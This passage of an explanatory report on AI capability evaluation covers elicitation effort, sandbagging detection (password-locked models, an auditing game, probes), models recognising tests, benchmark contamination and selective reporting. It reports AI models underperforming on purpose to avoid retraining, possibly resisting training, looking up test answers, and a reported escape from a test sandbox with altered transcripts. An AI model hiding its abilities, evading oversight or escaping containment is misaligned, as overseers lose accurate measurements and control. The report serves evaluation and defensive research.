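Evaluators testing for misuse don't have to be cleverer than attackers if they have better access. They can test a version of the model without refusals, as AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards disabled. They can also fine-tune the model and spend far more on computing than most users could. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. An evaluator worried about amateurs can stop much sooner than one worried about a government, whose abilities may be secret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)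 approves of one company's principle of matching its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it is concerned about, but says the company should specify what resources it assumes those attackers have.

A developer can also leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. The margin should be larger than any gain users might still find. Suppose a developer considers a score of 60% dangerous and adds safeguards at 45%. This 15-point margin would be too small if users could find a scaffold that added 28 points, as one did in Starace's comparison.

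A margin can also allow for future models. After testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected that OpenAI's models might reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 if they improved quickly. It thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. Barnett and Thiergart object that margins like these rely on early warning signs appearing well before the dangerous ability. The gap may be smaller than expected, and a better elicitation method could make both appear at once.

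Evaluators lose most of their advantage over attackers if a developer releases a model's weights or someone steals them. Attackers can then remove the refusals and fine-tune the model. They can also keep trying for years, with scaffolds and training methods that didn't exist at the time of the evaluation, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. A model that stays on the developer's servers is easier to control, but its users will also get better software, and tokens will probably become cheaper. An upper bound on a model's capabilities that relies on the evaluators' better access should therefore come with a date for retesting and a list of events, such as a theft of the weights, that would invalidate it sooner.

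### Evidence that elicitation was good enough

Evaluators can't prove that they have found the best method, but they can show that further effort had stopped helping. The usual way is to plot the score against the effort, most often measured in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply the curve is still rising at the largest budget, *B*:

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2))/log₁₀ 2

where *y* is the score at each budget and *g* is the gain in points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% with 50 million tokens and 43% with 100 million, *g* is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat when *g* is below 1. By that standard, all ten models they examined on a set of 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The standard is strict: each model made 355 attempts at these tasks, so two successes in the second half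 of the budget would be enough to count as rising.

A flat curve can also mislead, because a time or step limit can stop a run before the extra tokens help. A scaffold that handles long runs badly can have the same effect, so it is worth testing more than one scaffold. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million, and tried two other scaffolds without improving the result. Together, these checks are better evidence than the token curve alone. Evaluators could also plot scores against days spent improving prompts or the amount of fine-tuning data.

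Reading transcripts shows whether a model failed because it lacked the ability. In AISI's hacking tests, several agents gave up easily, and about 30% of their messages said in effect that they couldn't solve the task with the information provided. Two agents used tools in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions were to use one every turn. Better prompts or software might fix either problem.

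A low score may also result from faults in the test. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in one set of software tasks led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. They also report that errors and ambiguities in the tasks for a simulated airline help desk caused the test to understate performance by nearly 50%, on a measure that requires an agent to succeed in all five attempts at a task. Evaluators should read successful runs as well as failed ones, because correcting only the unfair failures pushes the score upwards. METR warned of this bias when it removed seven faulty tasks from its own results.

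A second team can find what the first one missed, as the Naptime project did with GPT-4 Turbo. If several teams work separately and none gets much further than the others, they are less likely to have missed a large gain. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they all used the same scaffold or had the same limited access. It would be more convincing if one team had specialised in fine-tuning and another in building agents.

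The evaluator should also report the effort put into the evaluation: tokens per attempt, number of attempts, days of staff time, scaffolds tried and any fine-tuning. NAAIMES advises recording every change, including settings the evaluators discarded, along with the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers can then compare this effort with the resources of a particular attacker. All this evidence rests on the assumption that the model used its full ability. A model trained to hide an ability could produce a flat curve and convincing failures.

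### When the curve is still rising

If a model's score is still rising when the test budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. It can support a claim that the model lacks a capability at the budget tested, but not at larger budgets. In April 2026, for example, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on its cyber ranges at the limit of 100 million tokens, and that AISI expected further gains with more tokens. The model's failure to complete the Cooling Tower range at that limit was therefore weak evidence that it couldn't do so with a larger budget.

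The evaluator whose model failed 60 times allowed 10 million tokens per attempt. If an expert would need many hours to take over the network, 10 million tokens may be too few, and every attempt could have failed for that reason. The evaluator can't tell this from the success rate, because it is zero at every budget up to the limit. The evaluator should instead measure how far the model got.

Suppose the attack has 12 steps, and the model completes an average of 5 steps with 2.5 million tokens, 7 with 5 million and 9 with 10 million. Each doubling adds two steps. If that continued, the model would finish the attack with about 30 million tokens, although the last steps might be much harder. The evaluator could still claim that the model succeeds in fewer than 1 in 20 attempts on this network with 10 million tokens. But it should withdraw the claim that the same limit would probably hold for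 a skilled user with a month to improve the prompts and tools, because that user might buy more tokens. To restore that claim, it would have to repeat the test with perhaps 40 million tokens and find that the model still fails.

If the model instead averaged four steps at both 5 million and 10 million tokens, more tokens alone would be less likely to help. The evaluator should then find out where the runs stopped. If the model kept failing to recognise a flaw it needed to exploit, that would support the claim that the model lacks the capability. If it lacked a tool that any attacker would have, the evaluator should supply the tool and run the test again.

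## What if a model has been trained to hide what it can do?

The calculations for the 60 failed attempts assume that the model was trying to take over the network. But it might have been sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability on a test, either strategically or because it was trained to. A sandbagging model could fail all 60 attempts however capable it was, so the failures would not be evidence that it lacks the capability.

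Running more attempts doesn't help, because a sandbagging model could deliberately fail those too. Claims that a model can do something don't have this problem, because a model can't choose to succeed at a task beyond its ability.

*Propensities Please* (2026), a study of models that fake good behavior, notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below a capability that may be unknown. Evaluators test the model because they don't already know what it can do.

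### Causes, and the evidence for them

A developer could tune a model to look weak, perhaps to avoid the safeguards that a capability threshold would trigger. As *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) recounts, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models can do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. But such experiments are not evidence that any developer has tuned a released model this way. Outside evaluators often have to rely on the developer's assurance that it hasn't, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

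Safety training can also hide an ability by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, give the example of "unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge but may only suppress it. They also suggest that if a developer trains a model to stop refusing requests, but checks only for explicit refusals, the model may learn to give poor answers instead. Refusals did hide abilities in gpt-oss, but Taylor and colleagues raise the switch to poor answers only as a possibility.

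The remaining cause is strategy. A model might underperform because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), Meinke and colleagues found strategic underperformance in some leading models in 2024, but they used scenarios designed to elicit it. *Propensities Please* uses a similar set-up, telling the model that a high score would get it modified and that it should secretly underperform. Such results show that models can act on this reasoning when someone supplies it, but they provide little evidence of how often a model would come up with it during an ordinary test.

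Newer models are better at hiding what they are doing when told to. GPT-6 Astra lowered its accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9% when instructed to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the company probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. The AI news publication Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. This is an informed concern rather than a documented case of sandbagging.

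### Password-locked models

To test whether a method can recover a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. This let them measure what a model could really do with the password, then test whether elicitation got the same performance without it.

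Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. Reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably. It needs no demonstrations, only a way to judge the model's answers. In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues built models with more robust locks. Taylor and colleagues report that fine-tuning could still recover the abilities, but steering the models' internal activity failed.

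Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their models differ from any that might naturally fail to show an ability. They also knew from the start that their models were locked, whereas a real evaluator has to work out whether anything is hidden.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied this harder problem in a game they published in December 2025. A "red team" prepared five models, training two to underperform on some tests unless they received a password and leaving the other three without this training. A "blue team" of three or four people then had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how any had been trained.

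The tests covered reasoning, coding, science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 points higher on some test with its password than without it. An honest model could score no more than 5 points below the model it was made from. The blue team could compare the models with a smaller one it knew was honest.

In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. A classification counted as correct if the estimate was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one.

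| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbagging models. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for four models, three of which were honest. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because the rules rewarded extreme ones, so the game is a poor measure of the team's calibration. The errors still show how easily a team can mistake an honest model for a sandbagging one.

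Yew was a copy of the small reference model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The team expected a larger model to do better and became suspicious when Yew didn't. An automated tool for reading transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspicious, because a score so close to half might be deliberate. Changing the prompt raised some honest models' scores more than it raised Cedar's.

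The best evidence in the first phase came from probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They correctly gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also gave false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) later supported that caution, reporting that probes perform differently across models and generalise poorly across types of deception.

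The team did better in a practice round with simpler models, where it identified one of two sandbagging models from transcripts and wrongly flagged none of the three honest ones. A method that detects crude sandbagging may therefore still miss sandbagging that is done more carefully.

Psychologists have another check for people who may be faking poor memory. On a multiple-choice test, someone who doesn't know the answers should score near chance, so a much lower score suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and has about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer. But *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so a model that scores near chance may still be hiding what it can do. The check is also useless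 for a task like taking over a network, where guessing almost never succeeds and a score can't fall much below chance.

### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned the models on a single transcript of Anthropic's Claude Opus solving a problem from the test. This restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak, the other sandbagging model, for the hacking challenges. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 36 points, which restored its full performance.

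The same training sometimes raised honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team continued to accuse it of sandbagging. The reference model also gained 10 points on one set of reasoning tasks. A jump after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, since it may have been honest but poorly elicited, or have learned something new. Oak's score rose by only 13 points when it received its password, so the training probably did more than remove the sandbagging.

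For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't detect it. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model lacks a capability often doesn't need to know why training improved its score. If training on one demonstration is enough to get the model to take over a network, and users will be able to fine-tune it, the developer should treat the model as capable. If users can't fine-tune it, the score after training may overstate what they could get the model to do, so the reason for the improvement matters more.

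The game was too small to provide error rates. It had only ten models, including those in the practice round, and one blue team. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Recovering two out of two is consistent with a true recovery rate as low as 16%.

The tests also had clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to spot in open-ended research. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. A model that had to reason its way to underperforming might reveal this in its written reasoning, making it easier to catch. But it might also resist elicitation in ways that password-locked models don't.

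### Will this training keep working?

The method requires a correct demonstration of the same kind of task. Training Cedar on one test usually improved it on others, but this didn't work for Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help with either model. For the most advanced tasks, evaluators may have no better model to provide a demonstration, and a human expert might need days to produce one.

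There is little follow-up evidence from 2026. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning small models on correct solutions did not recover a hidden maths ability when the training prompts didn't match the conditions in which the models underperformed. This doesn't contradict the result of the auditing game, where the demonstrations came from the test itself, but it shows that an evaluator can't assume every fine-tuning run will reveal a hidden ability.

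A model that understood the purpose of the training might also resist it. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such a model could perform well on tasks where it detects training and continue to underperform elsewhere. Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can only reward good performance that the model sometimes shows. OpenAI has since reported that, during reinforcement learning, one of its internal models sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behavior of future models, and in some cases avoided behavior that the training could reinforce. This makes resistance to training less hypothetical, though it is not evidence that the model hid an ability.

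### Models that recognise a test

A model that strategically underperforms only when it is being tested has to recognise the test. Nolan (October 2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, later measured this in GPT-6 Astra, using six simulated environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. According to OpenAI's system card, the model's written reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the very high setting was 27.7%. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

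These percentages count a model as recognising a test only when it writes this down, so the true rates may be higher. They also come from tests of propensity, and the rates could be quite different in tests of capability. An exam question is easy to recognise as a test, but a simulated company network might pass for a real one.

Knowing that it is being tested doesn't by itself lower a model's score. Students usually try harder when they know they are taking an exam. Evaluators need to know whether awareness changes the model's behavior, and they often can't tell. AISI found that Astra frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but couldn't say how much this influenced the model's behavior. Apollo saw low rates of misbehavior but concluded that they were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because rates of awareness were high and the testing period was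 short.

The same uncertainty affects small changes in capability scores. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biological tests and worries about sandbagging, but says the worry comes more from a general concern than from the scores. A small drop could also be chance or an ordinary side effect of training. An evaluator could look for a cause by running more and less realistic versions of the same task. If the model did much better when the task looked real, the evaluator would have reason to suspect it was holding back in the other version.

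### How far should failures move an evaluator?

A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the same evidence. Suppose the model in the running example either lacks the capability and always fails, or has it and would succeed in 1 in 20 attempts if it tried. A capable model that tried every time would have a 4.6% chance of failing all 60 attempts. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 22, meaning the failures are about 22 times as likely if the model lacks the capability. An evaluator who started at even odds would now put the chance that the model is capable at about 4%.

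Now let *s* be the chance that a capable model would sandbag on this test and fail every attempt. After *n* failures, the likelihood ratio is

LR = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.95^*n*)

The table shows the results for an evaluator who starts at even odds.

| Chance that a capable model would sandbag | Ratio after 60 failures | Chance that the model is capable | Highest possible ratio | Lowest possible chance that the model is capable |
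|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 4% | No limit | 0% |
| 5% | 11 | 9% | 20 | 5% |
| 30% | 3.0 | 25% | 3.3 | 23% |

The ratio can't rise above 1/*s*, however many times the model fails. If *s* is 30%, the first 60 failures lower the chance that the model is capable from 50% to 25%, and a million more would lower it only to 23%. By then, almost all of the remaining chance comes from sandbagging. The starting probability matters too. An evaluator who began at 80%, because an earlier version had succeeded, would still be at 57% after 60 failures if *s* is 30%, and at 27% if *s* is 5%.

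No study has measured how often models sandbag in practice, so the evaluator has to choose *s* by judgement. A developer that knows how it trained the model and has found no sign of sandbagging might choose 5%. An outside evaluator might choose 30% if the developer has a strong reason to make the model look weak and won't let anyone inspect the training.

Fine-tuning can reveal a hidden ability that extra attempts would not. Suppose the evaluator trains the model on a correct demonstration of a network takeover, and the model then fails another 60 attempts. If such training restores the ability in 90% of sandbagging models and doesn't teach it to models that lack it, the chance that the model is capable falls from 25% to about 4%, even with *s* at 30%. If the training works on only half of sandbagging models, the chance falls to about 14%. The auditing game is too small to show which recovery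 rate is more accurate, so the evaluator should report the assumed rate along with the result.

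## What if the model has already seen the test?

A test is contaminated when its questions, answers or close copies of them are in a model's training data, or in something the model can look up during the test. Contamination usually makes a model look stronger than it is, unlike sandbagging, which makes it look weaker. A high score may reflect earlier contact with the answers, as in Harding and Sharadin's example of a man who sorted vases he had already seen with their labels.

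### How test material reaches a model

Developers train models on web pages, and many benchmarks are on the web, so the simplest way for a model to see a test is through an exact copy in its training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) reports contamination levels from 1% to 47% across six multiple-choice tests. Copies can also enter later in training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported the model's score on ZebraLogic, and has since fixed the error.

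Training on reworded or translated test questions can also raise a model's score. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Yang and colleagues raised a fairly small model's score to GPT-4's level by training it on reworded test questions. Synthetic data, which AI models write for training other models, can contain many such rewordings. If a developer gives a model some benchmark questions and asks for thousands more like them, some of the results will probably be close copies, even if the benchmark itself never enters the training data.

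Even a test that never leaks may draw on public material. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test built from published case reports. A model trained on those reports may recall which gene caused a disease instead of inferring it from the evidence.

A model with internet access can also find answers during the test, even if the test is newer than the model. NIST searched the transcripts of its own evaluations and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved hacking challenges by looking up solutions posted online. OpenAI's o3 sometimes fixed a software bug by downloading a later version of the program that already contained the fix. In one challenge, NIST had left the answer in a configuration file that the agents could access. Such successes were rare. NIST puts them at no less than 0.3% of runs on the hacking challenges and 0.1% on the coding tasks.

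Web-searching agents can come across test answers much more often on older tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave such agents six sets of medical questions. On the worst affected set, their main agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 95% of those right. On a harder set, it found the answers to 22 questions without coming across the question's source, but got only 16 of them right. The researchers estimate that finding test material online raised scores by up to 4%.

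### Training for the test

Copied questions, paraphrases and looked-up answers are sources of error if the claim is that the model can work out the answers itself. Practice on similar tasks, by contrast, can improve the ability being tested. A developer who wants a model to fix software bugs has good reason to train it on thousands of bugs, and the model may become much better at fixing them. Its score on a bug-fixing test is then accurate for bugs of that kind, but is weaker evidence of how well it does other programming work.

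Copying can be hard to distinguish from practice, as an experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues shows. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half the model had never trained on. Training on superficially similar text that didn't contain equivalent problems barely helped. The model didn't improve on a second test of the same general kind, but this is weak evidence because it scored so close to chance there.

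Spiesberger and colleagues then tried a smaller dose, with 500 rewritten MuSR questions among 10,000 training examples. Three models each scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than copies trained without the rewritten questions. They based the dose on how often they had found in Olmo's data equivalents of each question from a coding test. But one training example in twenty came from a single benchmark, which may be a larger share than most developers include, even by accident.

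These models learned something real about MuSR-style problems, so the higher score is correct for a claim about those problems alone. It is too high for a claim about reasoning in general, and removing the memorised questions wouldn't fix that. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test from the same field alongside the first. A gain on only one suggests that the model has learned more about that test than about the field.

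### How to detect contamination

Most developers search the training data for long strings of words that also appear in test questions, and remove what they find. This search misses paraphrases. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the equivalent questions they had found in Olmo's data, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 11% for one coding test and 0.6% for another. Outsiders can't run this check unless the developer publishes the training data.

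Benchmark writers can make filtering easier by putting a canary string, a sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, in every file. A developer can then search for the string and discard any file that contains it. This works only if developers do the search and every copy keeps the string. Someone who translates a question or pastes it into a forum will probably leave the string out.

Evaluators can use statistical tests to look for signs of memorisation, such as an unusually high probability for the exact wording of a question. These tests don't require the training data, but further training can hide the signs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that even a short period of reinforcement learning weakened the signals used by most of the ten methods they examined. Evaluators can also ask the model to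 recite a test question. A model that succeeds has almost certainly seen the question, but one that fails may have seen it too.

The remaining method is to compare the model's score on the old test with its score on new or altered questions. This measures how much contamination changed the score, which the other methods don't, and it works however the test material got into the training data. But it is difficult to make the new questions exactly as hard as the old ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination.

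### New questions and altered ones

The best-known comparison uses GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new school maths problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to test whether models had memorised GSM8k, a popular set from 2021. The researchers paid people to write the new problems without help from AI, and matched them to the old ones by the number of steps and the size of the answers. When other people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People working under a time limit solved about as many new problems as old ones.

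The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The affected models could still do a lot of the maths. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but solved more than half of the new problems. Small drops are hard to interpret, because sampling error alone gives a score near 80% on 1,205 problems a margin of about 2.3 points either side.

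Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models with the largest drops assigned the highest probability to the old questions, which would suggest memorisation. The rank correlation was only moderate, at 0.36. The models with the highest and lowest probabilities were two versions of the same model, and their drops were similar. Some of the drops may have other causes, such as developers choosing the version of a model that did best on GSM8k, or training on data similar to GSM8k.

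Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores changed little with up to ten copies but jumped at about 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones, which solved almost none. The contaminated models had memorised the solutions word for word. All the models were far too small to do competition maths, so larger ones may behave differently.

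Rewording a test doesn't always remove the advantage of having seen it. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an invented fact that no model could have seen or worked out. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other half, then compared them on the same tasks. Seeing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and programming language. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gain was almost the same. An evaluator who only rewords a test may therefore find no drop in accuracy and wrongly conclude that the model hadn't seen it. A better check is to change the facts or numbers so that the correct answer also changes.

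### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding tasks that Qiu analysed, and developers widely used it to show their models' progress. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and urged other developers to do the same.

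One reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. OpenAI chose those 138 tasks for their difficulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the full set, of which the 82 faulty tasks make up about 16%. If a model can't pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it can score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

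The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of those tasks, the hidden test required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

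OpenAI's published examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores or what share of the tasks each model could recall. Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, while contamination raises them by helping models pass, so the total could be too high or too low as a measure of programming skill.

A test with little contamination can still be a bad test. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but withdrew that recommendation too later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score only about 70%, so the best model must have passed at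 least about a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

### Correcting a contaminated score

If an evaluator knows how many questions a model has memorised, a simple formula gives a corrected score. Let *c* be the share of questions that the model has memorised and always answers correctly, and *p* its success rate on the rest. The observed score is

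*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

For an observed score of 80%, the results are:

| Share memorised | Success rate on the other questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% |

Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the evaluator knows that the model has memorised 300 of them. That means it got 500 of the other 700 right, and the 95% interval for *p* runs from about 68% to 75%. But if the evaluator knows only that *c* is between 10% and 50%, *p* could be anywhere from 60% to 78%, even before sampling error. That range is more than twice as wide as the interval, and adding questions would narrow the interval but not the range.

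Outsiders rarely have a good estimate of *c*. Angulo and colleagues asked two people outside their team to examine model reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Of the 38 documents in the final analysis, only 5% gave full details of controls against direct copies in the training data. The two readers often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the figure is rough.

The formula assumes that every question is either fully memorised or unaffected. For *p* to describe the whole test, the memorised questions must also be no easier or harder than the rest. If the first assumption is wrong, the correction can be too large or too small. A model doesn't necessarily memorise every question it sees, so an evaluator who uses the share of questions in the training data as *c* will correct too much. In Singh's experiment, chance was 25%, and accuracy on the tasks whose facts the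 model had seen was only 28% to 36%, about what we would expect if the model had memorised between 4% and 14% of the facts and guessed the rest. Suppose half of a test's questions are in the training data and the model has memorised 14% of those. Then *c* is 7%, and an 80% score corrects to about 78%, not 60%. A larger model, or one that had seen the questions many more times, might remember far more.

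In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, however, training on some questions also helped with the others, so *p* would be higher than the model's success rate on problems of a different style. The formula doesn't correct for this because it removes only the effect of memorised answers.

A fresh test avoids most of these difficulties because it measures *p* directly. It can also help estimate *c*. If a model scores 80% on the old questions and 72% on equally hard new ones, *c* is (0.80 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or about 29%. An eight-point drop can therefore mean that the model had memorised more than a quarter of the old test.

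### Which claims does contamination damage?

Contamination mostly weakens positive claims. If a model takes over a simulated network by following a published walkthrough, this shows that it can find and follow instructions, but not that it could attack a network nobody has written about.

Contamination is less of a problem for claims that a model lacks a capability. If the model in the running example had read a walkthrough of the network and still failed 60 times, its failures would be stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. When a developer compares a score with a capability threshold, contamination is more likely to cause a false alarm than a missed danger. One exception is a claim that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one. If contamination raised the older model's score, the new model could match that score while being more capable. Broken tasks are another exception,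 because a model can fail them no matter how capable it is.

Comparisons between models are unreliable when their contamination differs. A model that scores 80% with 30% of the questions memorised has a corrected rate of 71%, so it is weaker than an uncontaminated model that scores 76%. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study of ways to improve mathematical reasoning, argues that contamination would affect all its methods similarly and leave comparisons between them mostly intact. That is reasonable for methods that start from models with the same training data, but not for models from different companies. Even equal contamination makes differences look smaller. If two models have each memorised the same half of a test, a true gap of ten points appears as five.

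Trends have the same problem, because a public test has had more time to enter the training data of newer models. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Scores would rise by the same amount if models' true success rate stayed at 70% but the share of tasks they had memorised rose from 16% to 36%. Nobody has shown that this happened, but we can't distinguish it from real progress using the scores alone.

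### Secret tests and what they cost

A private test keeps its questions out of training data, at least at first. But Angulo and colleagues point out that the model may still have been trained on the documents behind the questions or on similar tasks, and that it may be able to find the answers during the test. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k to several companies this way. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on it, but kept a few extra problems back in case it leaked.

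Holding back part of a public test lets evaluators check for contamination later, if the held-back part is big enough. With 100 questions, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so an 8-point drop could easily be luck. Researchers also can't use the held-back questions to study or improve the test.

Regularly renewing a test's questions limits how long a model has to learn them. LiveBench, for example, keeps adding questions from recent sources. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that such tests need continuous maintenance, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that new benchmarks quickly spread across websites and into other datasets. Renewal also makes trends harder to follow, because a lower score this year may only mean that this year's questions are harder. An evaluator can check this by running older models on the new questions.

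To stop models from finding answers during the test, evaluators can block internet access, remove leftover solutions from the test environment and read the transcripts. NIST suggests that test builders share solutions only on request. These controls can fail against a capable model. Angulo and colleagues report that in July 2026, models taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and into other organisations' systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached the answers. Investigators found that the transcripts had been altered, so reading them wouldn't have been enough.

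NIST is trying to run secret tests as a public service. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (July 2026) describes a voluntary programme in which organisations contribute unpublished data and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The data owners learn how well leading models do their task without releasing the data, and developers get a comparison in which no competitor has trained on the test.

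NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests, but the programme started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists the first subjects as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet help with claims about hacking or biological weapons. Participation is voluntary, so developers who expect a poor result can stay away.

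Outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes, which is a serious drawback given the mistakes OpenAI found in two public tests. A faulty question could remain for years, and readers have to trust the owner that the questions are sound and that nobody has leaked them. Independent reviewers can inspect the test under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else then has to trust the reviewers. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues promised to publish all the GSM1k problems by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Once a test is public, readers can check it, but developers can also train on it.

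## How does selective reporting mislead, and what disclosure corrects it?

Selective reporting means publishing some runs, model versions, tests or comparisons and omitting others in a way that changes the impression given. It can mislead even when every published number is accurate. If a developer tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score, readers who don't know about the other nine will probably think the model is better than it is.

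### The best of ten

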